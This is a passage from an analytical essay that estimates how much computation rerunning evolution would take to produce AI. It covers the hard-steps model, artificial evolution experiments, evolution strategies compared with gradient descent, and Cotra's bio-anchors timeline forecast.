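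Shulman considers three explanations of the evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm, it may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or an octopus, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain design by luck. A lucky design would be the smaller problem for engineers, because living animals still carry it and researchers can dissect them. A hard step just before humans would be much worse, because the human brain is the only working example.

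### What the timing shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from how late we appeared that intelligence rarely evolves, even on habitable planets. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion more. Carter asked how long evolution would take on average to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable forever. Nobody can calculate this from biology, so it could be almost any length of time. If it were far shorter than the habitable period, we should have appeared much earlier. If the two were about equal, it would be a strange coincidence, because one depends on biology and the other on the physics of the sun. The remaining possibility is that the average is far longer, in which case most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to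 appear late.

Carter explained the long average by a small number of hard steps, meaning essential steps whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson uses an analogy to show how such steps would look to the survivors. A burglar has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about the successes. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but the other three each take roughly a quarter to a third of an hour. In successful attempts, a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about as long as one with an expected time of an hour.

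We can still estimate the number of hard steps. Suppose that each step, once it becomes possible, happens at a low constant rate r. The chance that all n steps happen within a time t is then approximately

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × tⁿ / n!

Dividing this by the same expression for the whole habitable period T gives the share of successful planets that have already succeeded by time t:

share = (t / T)ⁿ

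For Earth, t is 4.5 billion years and T is 5.6 billion, so t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, the share is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

| Hard steps | Successful planets that succeed as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Seven hard steps are quite compatible with our history, 20 are unlikely, and hundreds are ruled out. On average, n hard steps leave 1/(n + 1) of the habitable period remaining after the last step. Earth has about a fifth left, which fits four steps best. Carter originally estimated only one or two because he thought Earth would stay habitable for as long as the sun burned steadily, about ten billion years. He revised the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

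The rates cancelled out of the second formula, so we can't tell from the timing how hard any of the steps were. A step with an expected wait of ten billion years leaves the same record as one with an expected wait of 10³⁰ years. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of luck that wouldn't show up in the timing. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear fills every niche and usually can't be scaled up. Then few planets would ever produce intelligence, and those that did would do so on an ordinary schedule.

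For AI, the most important question about timing is whether a hard step separates apes from humans. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil argues that there probably isn't one. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, but our ancestors went from ape to human in a few million. If a step that quick were hard, he says, there would have to be on the order of 100 hard steps, which doesn't fit the rest of Earth's history.

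This argument depends on how long the step had been possible before it happened. If only an ape could have taken it, it had been possible for about ten million years, out of more than a billion available. A single hard step would come that early less than 1% of the time, so Erdil would probably be right. But if many kinds of clever land animal could have taken it, it had been possible for hundreds of millions of years, and the short time from ape to human doesn't measure how long the step took to occur. The timing does make it very unlikely that two hard steps happened after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. With four hard steps in all, the last two would fall that close together only about 0.4% of the time.

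### Were there any hard steps?

Carter assumed that only improbability could have delayed our evolution for so long. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*) that the planet itself could have caused the delay. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, much as the model predicts.

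However, a step can look unique without having been improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts, the parts that carry out photosynthesis, only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have noticed. Or the first lineage to take a step may stop others from following. The first organisms to release oxygen could have outcompeted any latecomers, and their oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

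Humans may have appeared late because the Earth became fit for them late. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the planet's history. Mills and colleagues present this explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have refuted.

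Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist who had helped to develop the model, defended it six months later. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays and adds them to the mathematics. If the delays after earlier steps add up to Δ, the last of n hard steps comes on average at

(n × T + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson takes T to be 5.7 billion years and puts our arrival 80% of the way through it. Four steps fit best if there are no delays, but delays of 1.5 billion years lower the best fit to between two and three. He suggests photosynthesis and probably complex cells as the early steps. He also counts the origin of humans as a step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

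Telescopes may eventually help decide between them. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old planets like Earth, while Watson expects them to be very rare. But this would test the early steps, and a rerun of evolution depends much more on the last one, for which the two papers present less evidence. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and closes in about 1.1 billion years, we arrived just over a quarter of the way through it. That timing would be unremarkable for either an easy step that takes a few hundred million years or a very hard one that happened by luck.

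Mills and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the last step was hard. They cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals, and suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives. Still, the combination of small differences between humans and other animals could have been hard to evolve.

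### What luck adds to the computation

Erdil first considered correcting for luck by dividing evolution's computation by its chance of success. If one planet in 10²⁰ produces intelligence, 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes 10⁶¹. John Schulman remarked that parallel attempts are worth less than one longer run, which suggests that this correction is too large. Intelligence would be far more likely to evolve on one planet given 10²⁰ times as long than on at least one of 10²⁰ planets with ordinary lifetimes.

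In the hard-steps model that Erdil uses, the chance of success grows as tⁿ, where t is time and n is the number of hard steps. With ten hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, whereas doubling the number of planets only doubles it. Erdil derives the chance per planet from Hanson's model of civilisations that expand through space. Hanson estimates that they start about a billion light years apart, and a cube with sides of that length contains roughly 10²⁰ planets, so the chance per planet is about 10⁻²⁰. With ten hard steps, making the run 100 times as long multiplies the chance by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which is enough for roughly even odds. In general, luck adds about 20/n orders of magnitude to the length of the run.

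| Hard steps | Orders of magnitude added | Total, starting from 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10⁶¹ |
| 2 | 10 | 10⁵¹ |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 2 | 10⁴³ |

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Erdil's correction as adding between zero and six orders of magnitude, for a total of 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The correction is zero if the abilities that matter for AI all evolved within roughly the last ten million years and no hard step falls in that period. Six orders of magnitude is close to the result for three hard steps, the fewest that Hanson considers plausible. He thinks there were most likely six hard steps, and at most twelve.

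Six orders of magnitude isn't a firm limit, since Watson's best fit of two to three steps would add about seven to ten. The chance of 10⁻²⁰ is also only as reliable as Hanson's estimate of how far apart civilisations are. Erdil acknowledges that in an infinite universe the true chance could be arbitrarily small and intelligent observers would still exist.

Most of this luck may not matter for artificial evolution, however. Engineers don't need to evolve photosynthesis or complex cells, because they already have electricity and chips. If all the hard steps came before the first neurons, we don't need to correct for luck. Engineers could perhaps skip some later steps too. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks, and engineers could supply language from the start.

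If the step from ape to human was hard, the correction depends on how much of the total luck it needed. If three equally hard steps had a combined chance of 10⁻²⁰, each had a chance of about one in five million, and engineers who had to repeat only the last would need about 6.7 extra orders of magnitude. They would need nearly 20 if the last step required almost all of the luck, which the timing can't rule out. Schulman's point doesn't help with a single step, because doubling the number of attempts raises the chance as much as doubling their length does.

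Engineers would have one advantage over nature if intelligence requires several unlikely steps. Evolution on each planet has to start from the beginning, but a programmer can copy a simulated population that has passed the first step and start every later attempt from there. If there were three steps, each with a one-in-five-million chance, it would take about 10²⁰ independent attempts to get one that passed all three, but only about 15 million attempts going step by step. This works only if the engineers can recognise progress, and an early nervous system that will scale well may look no different from one that won't.

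The selection effect doesn't bias the evidence from deep learning. Our existence guarantees that evolution produced mathematicians and programmers, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers could train a neural network to do the same work. Since they have, a large part of human intelligence evidently doesn't depend on a design that evolution would find on only one planet in 10²⁰. This would be less reassuring if deep learning stalled, because the abilities that neural networks still lacked might be the ones that required luck to evolve.

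It is reasonable to add six orders of magnitude to the compute estimate in case intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, though the right adjustment seems at least as likely to be zero. With the most compute-intensive simulated environment, at 10⁴⁷ FLOP, the extra six orders would raise the compute needed to rerun evolution to 10⁵³ FLOP.

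## What has artificial evolution achieved, and how does it compare with gradient descent?

Estimates of how much computation it would take to rerun evolution assume that computation is all artificial evolution lacks. Yampolskiy traces the first attempts to the early 1950s, so we can check that assumption against a long record. In small experiments, selection has built complex programs out of simpler ones. The largest recent successes used a form of evolution that closely resembles gradient descent, and started from networks that gradient descent had already trained.

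### How evolution strategies work

Most large experiments on neural networks use a method called evolution strategies (ES). The computer makes many copies of a network, changes every weight in each copy by a small random amount, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula:

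w_new = w + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_nε_n) / (n × σ)

Here w is the original weights and n is the number of copies. The first copy has weights w + σε₁, where ε₁ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the changes. F₁ is that copy's score, and α (alpha) is the step size. The formula multiplies each copy's changes by its score, so the changes that worked best count most.

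The toy network has a single weight of 2, an input of 3 and a correct output of 9, and its score is minus the squared error. With σ = 0.1, one copy might have a weight of 2.1, which scores −7.29, and its mirror image a weight of 1.9, which scores −10.89. The fraction in the formula is then (−7.29 + 10.89) / 0.2, or 18. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.18, the same step that SGD made.

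Unlike gradient descent, ES doesn't calculate a slope, so it can train networks that contain abrupt steps or whole-number weights, which have no useful slope. It also needs only one score at the end of each attempt. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in ordinary reinforcement learning grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in an attempt, unless the designers use shortcuts that can bias the result. The noise in ES doesn't depend on the number of actions. This could be useful if deep learning stalled on long projects, where the only result may come at the end.

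### Why more weights need more trials

Two copies were enough to find the slope for one weight. But in a network with a billion weights, each copy's score combines the effects of a billion random changes, so the score doesn't show which changes helped.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much of each step this wastes. If the score changes smoothly, a step moves the network a distance of α in the most useful direction. It also moves the network sideways, in directions that have nothing to do with improvement. With d weights and N copies, the ratio of the two distances is

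sideways movement / useful movement = √((d − 1) / N)

For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the ratio is about 15,000. Reducing it to 1 would take 7 billion copies, one for each weight.

SGD avoids this problem by using backpropagation. After the network produces its output, the computer works backwards from the error, one layer at a time, using the slopes for each layer to calculate those for the layer before. A single backward pass gives the slope for every weight. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation, so calculating all the slopes takes roughly as much computation as running the network three times, whether it has a thousand weights or a trillion.

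According to *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026), the compute ES needs for an equally good step grows with the square of the network's size, because doubling the number of weights doubles both the compute needed to run each copy and the number of copies needed. Suppose a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure for GPT-4, used a network with a trillion weights. Replacing every backward pass with a trillion trials would multiply the compute by about 3 × 10¹¹, to 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That exceeds the 10³⁵ FLOP at the low end of the range for rerunning evolution, and it would only reproduce what SGD can do.

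However, the number of weights can overstate the difficulty. Salimans and colleagues describe a simple model that predicts one number from a list of measurements. If every measurement appears twice, the model has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and ES solves it just as fast if it makes suitably smaller changes to the weights. The difficulty depends on the number of directions in which the network has to improve, which they call the problem's intrinsic dimension. That number may be small for a network that can already do most of a task.

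### How much information selection provides

In ordinary selection, the computer keeps the best candidate and discards the others. Choosing the best of k offspring provides at most log₂ k bits of information, which is 1 bit for two offspring, about 10 bits for a thousand and about 20 bits for a million. ES gets more information from each generation because it uses all the scores. Ranking 30 copies from best to worst can provide up to log₂(30!), or about 108 bits, whereas identifying only the best one provides fewer than 5.

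At 20 bits per generation, 300 million generations would provide 6 billion bits, which happens to be about the capacity of the human genome. At Ord's rough figure of 3 bits per token, pretraining on 10 trillion tokens provides about 30 trillion bits. Both totals are upper limits, and the bits are not equally valuable.

Sex lets evolution gather information much faster than mutation alone. The physicist David MacKay modelled this in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If two parents mix their genomes, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, or about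 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

The square root comes from the variation that mixing creates. If about half the bits are good and the population is well mixed, the number of good bits varies from child to child like the number of heads in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000 for 100 million bits. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good bits. Each survivor has passed only a one-bit test, but a child can inherit improvements that were selected in many different ancestors.

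Artificial evolution usually can't exploit this when it works on neural networks. Two networks can do the same job with their parts arranged differently, so a child with half the weights of each may do nothing useful. The creatures in JaxLife, a simulated world described below, reproduce asexually for this reason. ES can combine improvements from many copies, but only because they are all slight variations on one parent.

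### What evolution can learn in theory

In the 2000s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities can evolve in a realistic amount of time. In his model, an organism is a function that gives a response, +1 or −1, to every circumstance it might meet. An ideal function gives the best response each time. To score an organism, Valiant multiplies its response by the ideal one in each circumstance and averages the results, so a perfect organism scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

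In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and a limited number of experiences gives an estimate of how well each performs. If any mutants beat their parent by more than a set tolerance, one of them takes over. Otherwise, one that performs about as well as the parent takes over. Valiant counts a class of ideal functions as evolvable if this process reliably gets close to a score of 1, whichever function in the class is the ideal. The numbers of generations, mutants and experiences may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the required accuracy.

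Selection in this model responds only to averages, and Valiant proved that anything evolvable can also be learned by statistical queries, a framework that covers gradient descent with noisy gradients. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman showed that evolution in this model is equivalent to a restricted form of statistical-query learning, in which the learner can propose any function but can find out only its approximate correlation with the ideal one.

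Feldman also proved that for any fixed distribution of circumstances, evolution can learn everything that statistical query algorithms can. Evolution is strictly weaker if the same evolutionary process has to work for every distribution. In that case, it can't learn linear threshold functions, though statistical query algorithms can. These functions add up weighted inputs and output yes if the total is high enough, which a single artificial neuron can do.

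These theorems don't suggest that evolution can escape the limits of SGD by being a different kind of search, since neither can learn parity. But the theorems describe how evolution acquires a fixed behaviour. Evolution could escape the limits less directly by producing an animal that learns from individual examples during its lifetime, as human brains may do. Evolution would still have to find that learning method through average scores, and researchers can also use SGD to train networks that learn, as in-context learning in language models shows.

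### Experiments with programs, mazes and simulated worlds

The best-known demonstration that selection can build something complex on a computer comes from Avida, a program in which short pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues began with a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Programs that evolved any of nine logical functions received extra processor time, and more of it for harder functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers and marks every position where their binary digits match. The shortest program the researchers knew of for EQU took 19 instructions, and with 26 kinds of instruction, there are nearly 10²⁷ sequences of that length.

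EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It did not evolve in any of 50 control populations, which were rewarded for EQU but not for the eight simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential, and some mutations that later contributed to EQU were harmful when they first appeared.

The control is the most informative part of the experiment for anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence. EQU evolved because the researchers could list eight simpler abilities that lead to it and reward each one. Nobody has such a list for running a research programme or managing a company, and rewarding only the final result would be like the control, which rewarded only EQU.

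Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search scores candidates by how much their behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates. They used it to evolve controllers for simulated wheeled robots in a maze, and compared it with selecting the robots that came closest to the exit in a straight line. They ran each method 40 times from scratch. According to The Next Web's *Why the quickest path to human-level AI may be letting it evolve* (2019), selecting for closeness succeeded in 3 runs, while novelty search, which ignored the exit, succeeded in 39. Robots selected for closeness kept getting stuck in dead ends near the exit, whereas novelty search did not reward robots for staying in dead ends that earlier robots had already reached.

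This method suits a maze unusually well because a maze has a limited number of places to go, including the exit. In a richer world, a creature can be different in endless ways that have nothing to do with intelligence.

In 2017 Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies (ES) could run efficiently across very many machines. The machines exchange only scores, not network weights, because each one can recreate the others' random changes from a shared list of random numbers. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on one 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On 51 Atari games, ES did better than A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 23 and worse on 28. It used about the same amount of computation as A3C but three times as much experience of the games. On simulated robots, ES matched another standard method with about a third as much experience for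 a swimmer, but needed eight times as much for a two-legged walker. These networks started from random weights, but they were tiny by today's standards.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, evolved learning algorithms rather than weights. Each candidate was a program with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. All three started empty, and evolution filled them with basic mathematical operations. For some simple tasks, only about one program in 10¹² was any good, but the candidates were so small that one processor core could test thousands per second. Evolution found linear regression and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent. In telling apart pairs of image categories, the best evolved algorithm was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a two-layer network that the researchers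 had tuned by hand.

AutoML-Zero shows that evolution can find a learning method that researchers did not build into the search. If deep learning stalls, artificial evolution would have to do this on a far larger scale. AutoML-Zero found gradient descent, along with tricks that human researchers already used, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time, so it matched human knowledge of small networks but did not go beyond it.

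Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried to evolve tool use and culture in a simulation called *JaxLife*. Its creatures are controlled by neural networks and live on a grid where they must find energy. They can send messages, reshape the land and program robots, which could in principle carry out any computation. There is no fitness function. Creatures that eat enough can reproduce, and each child gets its parent's weights with small random changes. The simulation leaves out realistic physics and bodies, so a single graphics processor could run 65,536 time steps with 128 creatures and 32 robots.

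The creatures developed simple farming. They formed diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them, and robots they had programmed helped produce the food. Over time, their actions also depended more on messages from their neighbours. But the strips later collapsed, and energy use fell. With 256 creatures, the swings were larger because the population kept exhausting its main source of food, and the creatures largely ignored messages. Lu and colleagues hoped longer runs with more creatures would produce more, but in the runs they reported, complexity rose and fell and did not accumulate.

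### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that ES can work on networks with billions of weights, at least for fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model. Until then, most researchers had assumed it could not. The experiments used only 30 copies of the model per step. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

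| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Every method got the same number of attempts at the training puzzles. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every run of evolution strategies (ES), so the comparison did not favour ES.

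*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that greatly reduces the computation needed for each trial. A full set of random changes to a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains nearly 17 million numbers. EGGROLL builds each set from two lists of 4,096 numbers, by multiplying every entry in one by every entry in the other. The altered copies of the model can then share most of their arithmetic, which speeds up training about a hundredfold for models with a billion weights. The researchers used EGGROLL to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights, and raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%.

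They also trained a small language model from random weights, which is a better test of whether ES can replace SGD. The largest run used 1,048,576 copies of the model per step. Its final error in predicting the next character was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained with SGD on the same amount of data per step. Random guessing would score 8, and good language models score below 1. The ES run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the SGD run.

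This suggests that extra computation can partly make up for a lack of data, which would help if deep learning stalled because useful examples ran out. But the evidence is thin, because the two networks had different designs, the improvement was only 5%, and both models were very weak.

Work in 2026 improved the method without removing its main limitation. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved that Sarkar and colleagues' shortcut adds only 0.098% to the noise for a 4,096-by-4,096 block of weights. The noise is still proportional to the number of weights in the block, so the shortcut makes trials faster but doesn't reduce how many are needed. Kaya and Hashemi's own version halves the squared error of each step for the same amount of computation, and they tested it on pretrained models with up to 14 billion weights.

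Chaubard and colleagues focused on training from scratch. They split a language model into separate networks that learn from different kinds of text, so that random changes to one don't add noise to the others' scores. With 8.4 million weights and 150 GPU-hours, two networks reached an error of 2.5 bits per byte, against 2.9 to 3.0 for a single network and 3.2 for their own run of EGGROLL. A version with 256 networks used 60 times as much computation as one with eight but lowered the error only from about 2.47 to 2.42. The separate networks also can't learn from one another, and the output layer was still trained with exact gradients.

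The difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning is very large:

| Experiment | Starting point | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues | Random weights | Small networks for games and robots |
| Sarkar and colleagues, language model from scratch | Random weights | 6 layers, 256 units wide |
| Chaubard and colleagues, main comparison | Random weights | 8.4 million weights |
| Qiu and colleagues | Trained by gradient descent | 0.5 to 8 billion weights |
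| Sarkar and colleagues, fine-tuning | Trained by gradient descent | Up to 14 billion weights |
| Kaya and Hashemi | Trained by gradient descent | Up to 14 billion weights |

Chaubard and colleagues mention one larger attempt from scratch, on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with about 124 million weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) extends fine-tuning to 32 billion weights and finds that ES beats reinforcement learning when a model gets several attempts at a problem and only one has to succeed.

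### Why 30 copies are enough after pretraining

With 30 copies and billions of weights, nearly all of each step is sideways movement, so it is surprising that fine-tuning this way works. One explanation is that pretraining leaves a model surrounded by slightly different models that are better at particular tasks. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, randomly changed the weights of large pretrained models, kept the best versions and let them vote on answers. This was competitive with standard fine-tuning. Around small models, improved versions were so rare that finding them took something like gradient descent. In a similar test on school mathematics problems, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports improved versions around 12 of 18 models.

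Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubted the explanation. They left the model's weights alone and added random numbers to its output scores for each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked as well as changing the weights, or better. The benefit may come from generating varied answers, selecting and voting, in which case random search found less in the weights than it seemed to. Either way, the pretrained model already contained most of the ability.

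Dailey and colleagues found that in several of their runs, every copy was worse than the original model for most of the training, yet the original kept improving. In a network with billions of weights, all random changes of a given size move it almost exactly the same distance, so they all do about the same amount of damage. The copies still differ a little in how bad they are, and those differences show which directions are less harmful. If a model solves 50% of its puzzles and its copies solve between 40% and 44%, a small step towards the copies at 44% can take the model above 50%.

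In one comparison, researchers moved the model a short way towards the best of 30 copies at each step. This worked less well than averaging over all 30. Evolution strategies at this scale succeed by estimating, very roughly, the direction that a gradient would give. No copy is fit enough to replace its parent, so the method has little in common with survival of the fittest, and its results are weak evidence that the kind of selection that produced brains would work on large networks.

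The sideways movement may also do harm. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that it can carry a model far from its starting point with little progress on the task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with ES lose earlier abilities. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still have a poor understanding of when ES scales well.

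### Why has no run kept growing?

No artificial evolution system has kept producing more capable creatures or programs the way natural evolution did. In his 2018 review, Yampolskiy considers several explanations, including incompetent programmers, environments that are too simple and even an error in Darwin's theory. He attributes the failure to the amount of computation required and the nature of software. Changing one character usually breaks a program, so a simple program can rarely become a complex one through small changes that each leave it working. One system he cites took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by stray characters, and over six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

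More computation would help with the first of these causes, but a search space without smooth paths needs a better way of representing candidates. Neural networks are one such representation, since a small change to a weight usually has a small effect. AutoML-Zero also weakens Yampolskiy's claim that nobody had evolved a program worth an hour of a programmer's time. It evolved a small neural network and its training procedure from basic arithmetic, which could easily take a programmer an hour to write, although Real and colleagues had supplied the three-part structure and the tests.

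Artificial evolution experiments have used far less computation than natural evolution did. A graphics processor like the one that ran JaxLife can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. By Cotra's estimate, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in 20 microseconds. If producing intelligence takes even a billionth of the computation evolution used, we should have expected JaxLife not to produce it.

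However, if computation were the only thing missing, larger runs should at least make steady progress. They do when the test is fixed and gives frequent feedback. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, the error in predicting text fell as the number of copies rose from two to a million. Simulated worlds have shown no such trend. JaxLife changed when it had more creatures, but it didn't become steadily more complex. Yampolskiy observes that, across the field, researchers would never turn off runs that kept producing interesting results, but they usually stop them because the results have levelled off.

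Hannun suggests some ideas that may be missing. Most experiments use a separate number for each weight instead of compact instructions like a genome's, in which a single mutation can change many connections in a coordinated way. Early experiments with compact instructions solved harder problems faster. A system with a fixed set of tasks also tends to stabilize once it has mastered them, so the simulated world may have to keep presenting new problems as its inhabitants improve. And nobody has a reliable measure of whether a simulated population is becoming more interesting, so it's hard to tell whether a change to the simulation has helped.

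Too little computation is probably the main reason that evolution hasn't trained a large language model from scratch, but that is the kind of problem that suits SGD best. Missing ideas seem at least as important an obstacle to open-ended growth. They would matter even more if deep learning stalled, because the tasks it couldn't do would probably be those without a fixed test or frequent feedback. With 10³⁵ or 10⁴¹ FLOP, researchers could run a great many trials, but they would first have to design a world in which each generation's progress made further progress possible.

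## When could a rerun of evolution be afforded?

Even if researchers solved these design problems and knew what world to simulate, they would still have to pay for the computation. Computing gets about ten times cheaper every seven or eight years. The price would have to fall tenfold fourteen times before a search that took 10⁴¹ FLOP cost as much as today's largest training runs. That would take about a century if the trend lasts, and silicon chips will probably reach their physical limits well before then. By the 2060s or 2070s, though, a project with a budget like the Apollo programme's might be able to afford a smaller search of 10³⁵ FLOP.

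### How Cotra's model works

In her biological anchors report, Cotra compares two amounts of computation for each year up to 2100. One is the amount that it would take to train transformative AI, which falls as algorithms improve. The other is the most that any single project could afford:

affordable FLOP = dollars spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar

Her forecast for a given year is the probability that the affordable amount is at least as large as the amount required.

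The AI researcher Rohin Shah set out Ajeya Cotra's assumptions in a comment on her post *Draft report on AI timelines*. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that by 2100 it would have fallen by a factor of about two million. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. After that, it would grow with that economy, at about 3% a year.

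The 1% limit is based on past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme suggest a government can spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for around four years. Cotra thought transformative AI would be worth more than either, so she raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. She also assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of one year's GDP for the run.

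The model also limits algorithmic progress, and it allows the most for the evolution anchor. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve that anchor's compute requirement every two years until it had fallen by five orders of magnitude, from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP.

With all six anchors combined, the model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that with the evolution anchor alone, the probability reaches 50% only in about 2090 and then stays there.

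A rough calculation shows why it stops rising. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If that improved two-million-fold, a dollar in 2100 would buy 2 × 10²³ FLOP. One per cent of US GDP was about $200 billion when Cotra wrote, and eighty years of growth at 3% would raise it to about $2.1 trillion. The largest affordable run in 2100 would therefore be

2.1 × 10¹² dollars × 2 × 10²³ FLOP per dollar ≈ 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP

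This is a little under half of Cotra's median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. That estimate is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the odds that this much compute would be enough are still close to even. By then prices and algorithms would have reached their limits, and at 3% annual growth another tenfold increase in compute would take 78 years.

The 2090 date depends on those five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Without them, the largest affordable run in 2100 would still be about 240,000 times too small.

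### Why the forecast was too slow

AI has advanced much faster than Cotra's model implied. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to a single input. He draws on John Crox's comparison of the inputs to Cotra's model, and to a later version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

The comparison uses effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate gives a 600-fold increase and the second gives a 140,000-fold increase. The amount of computation alone happened to grow 3.6-fold a year, so hardware and spending produced as much growth as the two forecasters had expected from hardware, spending and algorithms together. Better algorithms also tripled the effective computation from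 each FLOP every year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected a gain of about 30%.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. It found that the best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a network from 2012, to reach the same accuracy, which means the computation required halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. Alexander argues that she should have assumed a faster one. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

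Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

### Which gains would outlast a stall

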